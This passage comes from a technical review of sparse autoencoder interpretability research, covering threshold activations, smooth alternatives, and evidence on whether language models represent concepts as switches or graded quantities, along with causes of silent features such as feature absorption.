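Dividing a JumpReLU feature's input z by its threshold θ and subtracting 1 gives v = z/θ − 1. Every feature then outputs v + 1 when v is positive and zero otherwise. If θ = 2 and z = 3, then v = 0.5 and the output is 1.5, so doubling the decoder direction restores the original contribution of 3. For TopK teachers, Yin and colleagues first replace the ranking with a single threshold.

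The curve that replaces this jump starts out as

r(t) = (a₁t + a₂t² + a₃t³) / (1 + K²t²)

where t is v divided by a scale factor. Just above zero, the a₁t term dominates and the curve climbs steeply from zero. Far above zero, the highest powers dominate and the curve approaches the line v + 1. K sets how abrupt the climb is. The researchers choose the coefficients so that r is negative whenever t is negative, and the SAE turns negative values into zero. A feature below its threshold therefore still outputs exactly zero. The curve removes the discontinuity but keeps the cut-off, so the sub-threshold values are lost as before.

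They next adjust the curve to match the teacher's outputs on sample data, which brings the reconstruction error within 1–3% of the teacher's. Finally, they train all the weights and the curve on 20.5 million tokens while holding L0 near the teacher's value. As a control, they repeat this stage with the curve frozen. The results below are for layer 8 of the small model Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features.

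| Teacher | Version | L0 | Reconstruction error (× 100) | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Teacher | 122 | 2.60 | 0.404 |
| | Frozen curve | 122 | 2.54 | 0.358 |
| | Trained curve | 121 | 1.69 | 0.187 |
| JumpReLU | Teacher | 155 | 1.34 | 0.116 |
| | Frozen curve | 155 | 1.33 | 0.118 |
| | Trained curve | 157 | 1.31 | 0.116 |
| TopK | Teacher | 160 | 1.30 | 0.125 |
| | Frozen curve | 161 | 1.29 | 0.120 |
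| | Trained curve | 161 | 1.24 | 0.105 |

Smoothing the jump did not measurably harm the JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and training the smoothed curve improved them slightly. On Pythia-160M, the trained version had lower reconstruction error than the original for 32 of 36 SAEs, the same error for three and higher error for one. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower error for 27 of 36. Some of these gains are too small to mean much. For one JumpReLU SAE on Gemma, the error fell from 0.468 to 0.464, but repeated runs differed by about 0.007.

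For ReLU teachers, the rational curve began as an ordinary ReLU, with no jump, and developed a steep rise at the threshold during training. At matched L0, this closed about 80% of the gap in error between ReLU and TopK teachers. *AbsTopK* attributes the advantage of JumpReLU and TopK over ReLU to the fixed penalty per active feature that gives them their jump. The rational curve gets most of that advantage without a discontinuity, so the benefit seems to come from letting an active feature reach full strength quickly.

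Yin and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a rational curve can outperform JumpReLU at the same L0. In their proof, the same features stay active on the same tokens, and the improvement comes only from changing how readings above the threshold become strengths, so even in theory this advantage does not come from treating borderline cases better.

Smooth curves also have training problems. Steeper curves (K of 120 or more, versus 15 or 30 in the main experiments) matched the jump more closely at first, but their error rose during the final stage and did not come back down. In another run, the curve became positive again at strongly negative pre-activations and switched on almost every feature, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this.

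They did not study interpretability. Their only check was on a ReLU teacher, where classifiers using the whole dictionary were 93.71% accurate with the new SAE and 93.69% with the old one.

### Other soft cut-offs

*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a function called sparsemax, which subtracts a cut-off τ from every reading and sets negative results to zero. It chooses τ for each input so that the outputs add up to 1. For example, readings of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2 give τ = 0.7 and outputs of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. A feature's output rises from zero without a jump as its reading passes τ, but it still depends on the other features' readings, as in TopK.

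On GPT-2 small, this SAE had lower reconstruction error than TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU at all four dictionary sizes. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cut-off, because the design also replaces the usual encoder and the text experiments did not hold the number of active features equal. The baseline results are also odd. A larger dictionary should normally reduce error, but on one dataset TopK's error rose from 0.014 with 3,072 features to 0.059 with 6,144, then fell to 0.010 with 12,288. In a separate test on images, Wang and colleagues kept the usual encoder and changed only the activation function. Classification improved considerably over ReLU, but ReLU has no jump either, so this test does not compare a smooth activation with one that jumps.

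*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) smooths the TopK selection during training. A small network predicts how many features, k̂, each input needs. Each feature then gets a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to k̂, and the SAE multiplies each pre-activation by its feature's weight. A temperature setting controls how close the weights are to 0 or 1.

Stępień and colleagues found that, without exact zeros, the SAE in this design could encode information in features with tiny weights. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, a weight of 0.001 on every feature adds up to 16, the same total as 16 fully selected features. The researchers therefore switch to a hard TopK in the last phase of training and keep it when the SAE is in use.

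The finished SAE is competitive but not clearly better. On Gemma 2 2B with a target of 80 active features, it explained 87.4% of the variance with 74 features active, while BatchTopK explained 88.2% with 76. Its absorption rate was 0.093, compared with 0.116 for BatchTopK and 0.015 for a Matryoshka SAE. *ClasSAE* (2026) keeps BatchTopK's hard selection and uses a soft version only to compute gradients during training. Adding random noise before the selection, as in the SAEs that Baker and Li studied, also blurs the cut-off.

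JumpReLU's jump therefore looks unnecessary, at least for reconstruction. Exact zeros are harder to remove because they stop an SAE from spreading information over thousands of weakly active features. The rational curve, sparsemax and the finished SoftSAE all still discard readings below a cut-off, so their results show that a feature's output can rise smoothly once it is active, but not how much evidence of a concept lies in the discarded readings.

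## Do language models themselves represent concepts as on or off?

Language models respond to some changes almost like a switch, most clearly when researchers gradually change one prompt's activation vector into another's. The evidence for single concepts is mixed. The language a model is using behaves much like a set of separate states, while the nesting depth of brackets is a graded quantity that one small model turns into a yes-or-no answer only at the end. None of these experiments used an SAE's threshold to look for switches in the language model.

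### Why two states would help a network

The error-correction layers that Hänni and colleagues designed rely on each concept having only two values. For example, such a layer could turn every reading below 0.3 into 0 and every reading above 0.7 into 1, which would restore 0.2 to 0 and 0.9 to 1.

This works because no concept is ever truly present at a strength of 0.2. If one were, the same layer would erase it. On-or-off values are therefore useful where a network computes with many overlapping concepts, but this advantage doesn't extend to information that later layers need in graded form.

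Researchers can test one prediction of the theory without knowing the model's true concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that a network with this kind of error correction should respond more to a push along a concept's direction than to an equally large push in an arbitrary direction.

### Moving from one prompt to another

The experiments in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* used whole prompts. The researchers took the activation vectors A and B of two prompts after the model's first layer, at the last token. They then ran the model on the first prompt with its vector replaced by

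A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the vector at the last layer moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was", followed by either "very" or "in". The output was nearly flat except for one sharp change, and the difference between the scores of the two most likely next words followed a similar curve. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers concluded that similar prompts share a stable region while dissimilar ones lie in different regions. But they scaled each curve to end at 1, so a curve that rises steadily can represent a small total change. The output still varies gradually inside a region.

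Training creates these boundaries. The curves were close to straight lines in models with random weights. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves became steeper with more training and in larger models. In the smallest model, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign between one prompt and the other while the output crossed only one boundary, so a boundary is not the cut-off of a single neuron.

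The pattern appeared in several model families but not in Gemma. This exception matters here because many public JumpReLU SAEs are for Gemma 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later did find flat stretches in Gemma 2 9B, using a different kind of shift.

*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports a related effect. When researchers moved an activation vector off its usual path in a middle layer, later layers tended to bring it back, but vectors moved at the very start of the network often ended up far from that path.

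These results support the idea that models suppress small deviations, but replacing "very" with "in" changes many concepts at once. A model could switch sharply between two readings of a sentence and still use the strength of each concept in a graded way.

### Moving along one concept's direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested directions that were closer to single concepts. They built these directions from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated activation vectors at layer 2 towards one of these directions, without changing the vectors' length, until the change near the end of the network reached a set level. They repeated this with mixtures of two directions.

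Let c₁ and c₂ be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture that just reaches the set level, each as a fraction of the amount needed when that direction acts alone. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

c₁ᵖ + c₂ᵖ = 1

If p = 2, a pure direction and a mixture of the same size have the same effect on the model. If every concept had its own independent threshold, p would be infinite, because a mixture would have no effect until one of its two parts was large enough on its own. The last column below, calculated from the formula, shows how much larger an even mixture must be than a pure push to have the same effect.

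| Directions | Exponent p | Extra size needed for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions in Gemma 2 9B | 2.02 (median) | under 1% |
| SAE feature directions in Gemma 2 9B | 2.19 (median) | 3% |
| Directions from prompt pairs in Gemma 2 9B | 2.30 (median) | 5% |
| True concept directions in a toy network | 3 to 3.4 | 12–15% |
| Independent thresholds | infinite | 41% |

The preference for concept directions is small but consistent. It appeared in six models for the directions built from prompt pairs, and it faded as the researchers rotated those directions towards random ones. It may be small partly because the directions are only approximately right. In the toy network, which removes noise from concepts that are strictly present or absent, directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave exponents of only 2.3 to 2.6.

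An exponent above 2 can arise without a switch. If the model's response grew smoothly with the cube of each concept's strength, p would be 3 and there would be no threshold. The SAE result also comes from only the 33 most active features in a dictionary of 16,000, so it provides no evidence about rare concepts. The researchers suggest other explanations for the flat stretches. For example, normal activations may lie on a curved surface, and later layers may move stray vectors back to it.

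*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey in which removing an active SAE feature harmed the model's performance much more than doubling its strength. Weakening a feature affected the output almost as much as removing it. The difference between removing and doubling is what we'd expect if later layers responded only to whether the feature was present, but it could also occur if they responded to its strength. On text that is obviously Arabic, a stronger Arabic signal can't change the predictions much, whereas removing the signal takes away information they depend on.

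### Separate basins for languages and refusal

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, examined the full length of a concept's direction. They rotated an activation vector around a full circle, passed each point on the circle through several layers, and measured how fast the output moved per degree of rotation. Where the output moves slowly, the layers shrink small differences, and the researchers call such a stretch a basin. A peak in speed between two basins marks a boundary.

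They found a boundary between most pairs of real activations, while pairs of artificial vectors with the same overall statistics usually shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores between 0.938 and 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The language of the text was the clearest example. Along the direction from English to Chinese in a Llama model, activations had two basins. The model's most likely next token was usually English in one and Chinese in the other. Adding a Greek direction revealed a third basin. Refusal gave a similar but less uniform result. At many tokens in a normal answer, the researchers found a second, shallower basin in the direction of refusal. Moving the activation at just the first token of the answer into that basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

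If pushing an activation works by moving it into another basin, aiming for the bottom of that basin should work better than pushing it by a fixed amount. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model switch from English to Chinese on 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows how often the top prediction was still a non-Chinese token.

| Choice of strength | Wikipedia | Other web text |
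|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned in advance | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Bottom of the next basin | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each token | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the basin helped, so its position matters to the model's behaviour, but doing so closed only about 9% of the gap to the best possible strength on Wikipedia and 37% on the other text. The bottom of a basin is therefore not always where the model is most firmly "in Chinese".

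The switch in the top prediction is weaker evidence than it looks, because gradual changes in the scores can also produce it. For example, if an English word's score falls steadily from 5 to 3 while a Chinese word's score rises steadily from 3 to 5, the top prediction flips halfway. The speed measurements avoid this problem, but they show only that the output moves more slowly in a basin than at its edges. Later layers can still receive graded information from inside the basin. Large rotations also remove part of the original vector while adding a concept. A 60-degree rotation halves the vector's component along its original direction.

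Most text is in one language at a time, so it makes sense for a model to represent languages separately. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated structure among very similar activations, such as those for one word in slightly different contexts, which may lie along a continuous surface.

### Circles that look like sets of switches

Some information needs more than one dimension to represent, so a single on-or-off feature can't capture it. Researchers have found that language models can arrange the days of the week and the months of the year around circles. They call a set of activations that varies continuously in several dimensions like this a feature manifold. An SAE can divide a manifold into pieces that each look like a separate on-or-off concept.

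*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* demonstrates this with artificial points spread around a circle. The researchers trained ReLU SAEs with different numbers of features, including 4, 8 and 24. Each feature was active on its own arc, and SAEs with more features had shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss.

A hard threshold makes the pieces look even more discrete. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and a JumpReLU feature points towards one spot on it, with a threshold of 0.97. The feature is active only within about 14 degrees of that spot, or on 8% of the circle, and when active its output always lies between 0.97 and 1. Thirteen such features cover the whole circle. Each one looks as if it is either off or on at an almost constant strength, even though the underlying quantity varies smoothly around the circle.

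Even a histogram of the pre-activations could mislead, because two humps do not prove that there are two states. In this example, each pre-activation is the cosine of the angle between a point and the feature's direction. A cosine changes slowly near 1 and −1, so points spread evenly around the circle produce values that bunch up at both ends. Only a third of the values fall between −0.5 and 0.5, whereas half would if the values themselves were evenly spread. The threshold also lies inside the upper hump rather than between the two.

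Tiling is a problem if it uses features that could represent other concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models SAE training as allocating a limited number of features among concepts. If concepts are strictly on or off, one feature captures each concept completely, so an SAE with N features learns the N most common concepts. If a concept is a manifold, adding more features can keep improving how well the SAE represents it.

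In the mathematical version, the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and spending n features on a concept reduces its loss to n^(−β). When β is larger than α, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for example, a dictionary 100 times larger finds only about 29 times as many concepts. The researchers also simulated a case in which the most common concept was a manifold and all others were strictly on or off. In the worst conditions they show, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts because most of the other features represented parts of the manifold.

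Real SAEs may not behave this way. When the researchers let the artificial points vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra features soon stopped helping and the SAE didn't tile the manifold. Nobody knows the true frequencies of concepts in a language model or the shapes of most of its manifolds, so the paper leaves open how common the problem is. But finding many features that each look discrete is not good evidence that there are equally many discrete concepts.

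### Counting first, deciding later

A small model trained on Python code uses graded and on-or-off information together. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained models with almost all weights at zero, which makes it easier to see how the remaining parts interact. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, leaving a small circuit.

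One task was to close a list with either one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was nested inside another. The circuit works in three steps:

1. It detects each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages these detections over all the preceding text. The size of the result represents the nesting depth.
3. A second attention head compares that size with a fixed competing score and becomes strongly active only if the list is nested.

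The first head's output is graded, and the second head turns it into a nearly yes-or-no answer. The cut-off is steep but continuous, because attention weights change smoothly. Someone who examined only the last step would conclude that nesting is on or off, even though the second step contains a quantity that varies with depth.

The researchers confirmed that the size of the average matters by testing the model on longer lists, where the same brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. On long nested lists, the model wrongly closed only one bracket, and its errors closely followed the fall in the average. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may also rely on a graded average, although the shared error doesn't prove that they have the same circuit.

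The team then tested how much of each circuit would work with on-or-off units. They replaced every unit's value with one of two numbers, using the lower number if the original value was below the midpoint between the two and the higher number otherwise. To find good starting numbers, they tried cut-offs at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way between the unit's smallest and largest values. For each cut-off, they averaged the values on each side, and they kept the pair of averages that did the least harm. They then gradually turned each unit's normal response into a hard step.

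All circuits started from the same task loss of 0.15. After the change, many still performed their tasks, though the paper describes the results as very noisy and shows the losses only in a plot. Two trends stood out. Circuits from larger models generally tolerated the change better when the number of non-zero weights was the same. At a fixed model size, so did circuits from models with more non-zero weights. (The paper calls this number L0, which is a different quantity from the L0 of an SAE.)

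The second trend is surprising because fewer non-zero weights gave smaller circuits, which are otherwise easier to understand. The trend may arise because a unit with few connections has to carry more information in how strongly it activates, while a less restricted model can spread that information over several units.

Some units were hard to convert to on-or-off values. One in the bracket circuit had three levels, for text outside a list, inside a simple list and inside a nested list. The values of others grew steadily through the text so that the model would attend more to recent tokens.

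Success on these tasks is weak evidence that a unit is on or off in general. Each task has only two possible answers, and its inputs often differ in only one way. In the quotation-closing task, for instance, one unit is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one. Two values are enough because the task contains only two kinds of mark, but the same unit might take many more values on ordinary code.

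A model trained this way may also differ from an ordinary language model in exactly the respect that matters:

- In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each unit therefore has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading concepts over many units. That should reduce interference and with it one of the reasons to use on-or-off values.
- The researchers built a hard cut-off into the model itself. At many points, it keeps only the quarter of values that are largest in size and sets the rest to zero, much like a TopK SAE. An ordinary model has no such step.
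- The models are small and know only Python code.

The first difference could make on-or-off values less common than in ordinary models, and the second could make them more common. The binarisation results therefore show what a network can do under these constraints, but not how often an ordinary model does it.

### Two theories of basic features

Two papers from late 2026 argue that a model's activations are built from a fixed set of basic directions, or "atoms". The strength of each direction could still vary continuously, so this would not show that features are either on or off.

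*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions from a large dictionary, each with a positive strength. The paper proves that such a dictionary is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that describes the same vectors exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some inputs.

The proof requires strengths to vary enough that, for each combination of K concepts, the possible strengths don't fit into a finite number of lines, planes or similar flat subsets. If two concepts could only be on or off, their strengths when combined would always be (1, 1), which lies on a single line. The uniqueness result therefore doesn't cover a model whose concepts are all strictly on or off.

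A second theorem predicts that larger SAEs will recover more of the true directions, starting with the most common. It assumes that concepts' genuine strengths are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no gap even just above zero, so concepts can be arbitrarily weak.

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

- About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE.
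- SAEs trained on different sets of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. A standard method that looks for the directions of greatest variation shared at most 15%.
- The largest SAEs were best at finding general concepts and their more specific versions at the same time.

These results support a stable set of directions, but they don't test whether the strengths are all-or-nothing. How later layers use those strengths would also be hard to test in the models Peng and colleagues chose. They studied two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for purposes such as search. That vector is the model's final output, so there are no later layers that could respond to it in a graded or switch-like way. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next step. They also argue that circles and other manifolds fit their theory, because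 a few basic features with correlated strengths can together trace out a curve.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, make nearly the opposite assumption about weak strengths. They assume that the weakest genuine strength is large enough to stand out from the interference, and prove that an SAE with thresholds can then identify the right features.

Suppose ten concepts are present at once, each with a strength of at most 1, and any two directions overlap by at most 0.02. Interference can then raise the reading of an absent concept to 0.2 and lower the reading of a present one by up to 0.18. If every present concept has a strength of at least 0.5, its reading is at least 0.32, and any threshold between 0.2 and 0.32 separates present concepts from absent ones. If concepts can be arbitrarily weak, no threshold is guaranteed to work. The theorem shows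 why a gap between zero and the weakest present concept would make thresholds reliable, but it assumes that gap exists.

Hu and colleagues tested a version of JumpReLU with separate thresholds for positive and negative readings. In all eight combinations of model and data, it had the best average scores on both reconstruction and a measure they call stability, which depends on how much the features' directions overlap and how many features are active together. An SAE could score well on both measures even if many readings lay close to its thresholds.

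The researchers also compared their features with a database that breaks word meanings into basic components. Only about 1% of these components matched a single feature, and most required a combination of more than six. A human concept could therefore appear graded even if each feature were strictly on or off, because any number of its features might be active.

### Varying a concept's strength through the threshold

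The most direct test would shift activation vectors in the same way, but along the direction of a feature with a known threshold. Researchers would raise the feature's pre-activation on each token in small steps from zero, through θ, to the values it has on clear examples of the concept. They would feed the shifted vector, not the SAE's reconstruction, to the rest of the model and record how later activations and the scores of relevant next tokens change.

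If the model's response jumps at the SAE's threshold θ, that would mean the model has a cut-off at the same point. A jump elsewhere would mean that the SAE's threshold is in the wrong place. If the response changes smoothly, the on and off states would exist only in the SAE.

Averaging across tokens can hide sudden jumps. If 100 tokens each jump suddenly, at points spread evenly between 0 and 2, their average response is almost a straight line, so researchers would need to examine tokens one at a time. Probabilities can make a steady change look sudden. If a token's score relative to its only alternative rises steadily from −5 to 5, its probability goes from 12% to 88% within the middle two fifths of that range. Scores and internal activations are safer measures. Directions also overlap, so a shift meant for one feature changes the readings of others, and researchers would need to compare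 its effects with those of same-sized shifts in random directions.

Each experiment above covers part of this test, but none compares the model's response with an SAE's threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used directions from a public JumpReLU SAE, but they measured the angle at which the overall response reached a set level. Finlayson and colleagues tracked the response along directions for language and refusal, which did not come from an SAE. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers gradually changed the unit for quotation marks in a sparse model and transferred the change to an ordinary one. The ordinary model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply, but such a rise can come from a steady change in scores.

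The sizes involved suggest that jumps at θ are probably uncommon. In Anthropic's recipe, thresholds start at 1.7% of the typical length of an activation vector in a model with 4,096 dimensions. Adding that much at right angles to the vector turns it by only about one degree. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used rotations of 20 to 30 degrees in the example where they visibly changed a model's text, making it write about poverty or about a woman. The comparison is rough because thresholds move during training and the two figures come from different models. But if learned thresholds are similarly small, a feature can cross θ while the activation is well inside a flat stretch, where the model barely responds.

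Thresholds also depend on λ, so two SAEs for the same layer can give matching features different thresholds. If the model switches a concept on at a single value, that value can't match both thresholds. Both could still be consistent with a single switch if the feature's readings have a real gap, because the two thresholds and the model's switching point could all lie inside it.

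## Why does a feature stay silent on text that contains its concept?

A feature can output zero on relevant text because its pre-activation is just below the threshold. Alternatively, other features may outrank it, a more specific feature may become active in its place, its label may be too broad, or the language model may not have represented the concept on that token. Lowering the threshold reliably helps only in the first case. The best evidence on these causes comes from one simple task, recognising the first letter of a word.

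### Five causes of a miss

Suppose a JumpReLU feature labelled "starts with S" has a threshold of 1 and outputs zero on the word "short". If its pre-activation is 0.95, it narrowly missed the threshold. If it is 0.1, several causes are possible. Telling them apart also requires checking whether a linear probe detects the concept in the same activation vector and which other features are active.

| Cause of the miss | Pre-activation | Linear probe | Other features |
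|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Just below θ | Detects the concept | Nothing unusual |
| Displacement (TopK designs) | Positive, possibly high | Detects the concept | At least k have higher readings |
| Absorption | Reduced, often to about zero | Detects the concept | A more specific feature also writes the concept's direction |
| Feature narrower than its label | Low, as on unrelated text | Detects the concept | Another feature may cover the remaining cases |
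| Concept missing from the model's activations | Low | Finds nothing | None write the concept's direction |

Labels are often too broad because people write them from a few strongly activating examples. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports that an SAE for the earliest layer of Gemma 2 2B has one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Someone who saw only lowercase examples might label the first feature "starts with L" and then count every word starting with a capital "L" as a miss. The first feature is not at fault, and the remedy is to monitor both.

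If the model has not represented the concept, no threshold can recover it. But a failed probe doesn't prove that the representation is missing. The probe may have been trained on too few examples of that kind of text, or the model may store the information in a form that a linear classifier can't detect.

### Interpretable features that miss similar texts

People usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, so they don't see texts that contain its concept but don't activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 snippets that activated it, including the ten strongest in a sample of two million tokens, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones with the same traits. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

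GPT-4.1-mini received no verbal description of the feature. In early trials, automatic descriptions had made the generated texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many of the descriptions were too general. Leaving them out reduces the risk of blaming a feature for a bad description, although GPT-4.1-mini must still infer the pattern and may choose one that is too broad.

The researchers also excluded features that would have made the test unfair. Each feature had to have 15 activating snippets in the sample, which ruled out rare features. It also had to stay active on at least 90% of its snippets after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens. In the widest SAEs, the 90% rule removed 79% of the features they collected, so the results mostly describe common features that need little context.

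The main test used a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE with a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 of those had 0.2 or lower. These estimates are rough because each feature was tested on only ten texts. A feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 probably have a higher sensitivity than measured. Sampling error is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest scores.

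To check that the generated texts contained the concept, annotators rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the 24 texts that had activated it. With so few texts, this difference could easily be chance. The annotators rated only one of the 62 texts as unrelated, but they rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or weakly related.

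The silent texts usually contain what a person would take to be the concept, but the feature may follow a narrower rule that people don't notice. Context can also matter. Failures were more common when five or fewer tokens came before the word meant to activate the feature, which was the case in about 30% of the generated texts. Eight highly interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and the researchers think these short lead-ins may be the reason for three of them.

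Wider SAEs had lower sensitivity. Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features were active. It also appeared in all seven designs they tested at smaller sizes, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to keep general features intact as the dictionary grows.

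Tian and colleagues do not attribute the misses to thresholds. They recorded whether each text activated the feature and did not analyse activation strength. They found that SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity, which could be due to lower thresholds or less absorption. Plain ReLU SAEs, which have no positive threshold, had the lowest sensitivity of any design on Gemma 2 2B and were among the lowest on Pythia-160M. This is weak evidence against thresholds as the main cause, because the comparison between designs is noisy and a ReLU feature's bias can act as a cut-off.

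### How absorption works

Absorption is the best understood of the five causes. An SAE could represent the word "short" with two active features, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. But because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can include the "starts with S" direction in the "short" feature's decoder vector and keep the general feature off for that word. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active feature.

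Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty rewards this. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation vector is s for an ordinary S word and s + w for "short". Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1, and suppose that

- the general feature reads s − δw and writes s
- the specific feature reads w and writes w + δs

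On "short", the general feature's pre-activation is (s − δw)·(s + w) = 1 − δ, and the specific feature's is 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w

which is exact for every δ. The two strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as δ rises, and training pushes the general feature towards zero on "short". An L0 penalty saves nothing until the general feature switches off, and then saves the full λ.

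A hard threshold can turn partial absorption into a complete miss. If δ = 0.8, the general feature's pre-activation on "short" is 0.2. A ReLU feature would output 0.2, but a JumpReLU feature with a threshold of 0.3 would output zero, with a reconstruction error of only 0.04. Lowering the threshold here would restore the activation, but only at a fifth of its usual strength.

The same thing happened in a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues, who trained a ReLU SAE with four features on data made from four concepts whose directions were at right angles. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the first concept's feature went silent whenever both were present. A ReLU's threshold is zero, so absorption doesn't require a positive one. Absorption became partial when the researchers let the first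 concept's strength vary a little. Its feature activated at 1.00 when the concept occurred alone and at 0.22 when both were present at full strength. With both present and the first concept weakened to 0.75, the activation was zero.

### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by giving it prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activation vector at the word itself, then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. No SAE's features were as accurate as the probes.

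In a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3, one feature detected words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on nearly every S word in a sample prompt but inactive on "short", although a probe for words starting with S classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. A second feature, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction overlaps with the probe only about a fifth as much as the main feature's does, but it was about five times as strong on that token, so it contributed about the same amount of "starts with S".

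The researchers next tested whether the model used this contribution. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. After they took the S direction out of the "short" feature, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that the word starts with S, even though the "starts with S" feature had an activation of zero.

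They then counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs. They classed a token as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main features for the letter are silent, and one other feature overlaps with the probe direction and matters much more than the rest for spelling the word. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is only weakly active.

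### How much do letter features miss because of absorption?

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) returned to the first-letter task with 36 SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and nearly 169,000 tokens. Half the SAEs used ReLU and half used TopK, so the results don't cover learned thresholds. For each letter, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 19% of the tokens these features missed were cases of absorption.

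Many of the other misses seem to come from the language model itself. The most common kind of letter feature was broad, missing a median of only 3% of its letter's tokens but also active on many other tokens. The feature for "b", for example, was active on "getBean" and "listBox". A more accurate label would be "the letter near the start". On the tokens that these broad features missed, the probe was right only 36% of the time, compared with 97% on the tokens they caught. Many of the missed tokens were not English, such as Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-", and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes their first letter only weakly.

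More precise features missed more of their letter's tokens, a median of 18%. The probe classified 81% of the missed tokens correctly, so most of the information these features missed was available in the activation vector. But only 5% of SAE-letter combinations had a feature this precise. In some of the sparsest ReLU SAEs, no feature represented the letter well, and no other feature compensated for the misses.

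Zhang and colleagues also examined pre-activations on tokens where a specific feature was active and the letter's main feature was silent. In TopK SAEs with k = 20, the main feature's pre-activation was positive on 85–96% of these tokens, compared with 2–12% for a random feature. Where it was positive, the main feature was silent because other features had larger pre-activations and filled the top k. The main feature rarely ranked close to the top k, except at k = 20. At k = 80 and above, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900, so k would have to be several times larger to include it.

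Someone watching a single feature doesn't need to raise k, because they can read that feature's pre-activation directly. The results suggest that this could recover some misses, since the silent feature still ranked in the top 1–4% of the dictionary. In ReLU SAEs it ranked in the top 0.3–3%, although its pre-activation was zero or negative. Pre-activations can therefore contain information about a concept below zero as well as between zero and a threshold. But these ranks are relative to other features on the same tokens. To learn how many false alarms a lower cut-off would cause, researchers would need the same feature's pre-activations on words that start with other letters.

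### Is absorption always a hierarchy?

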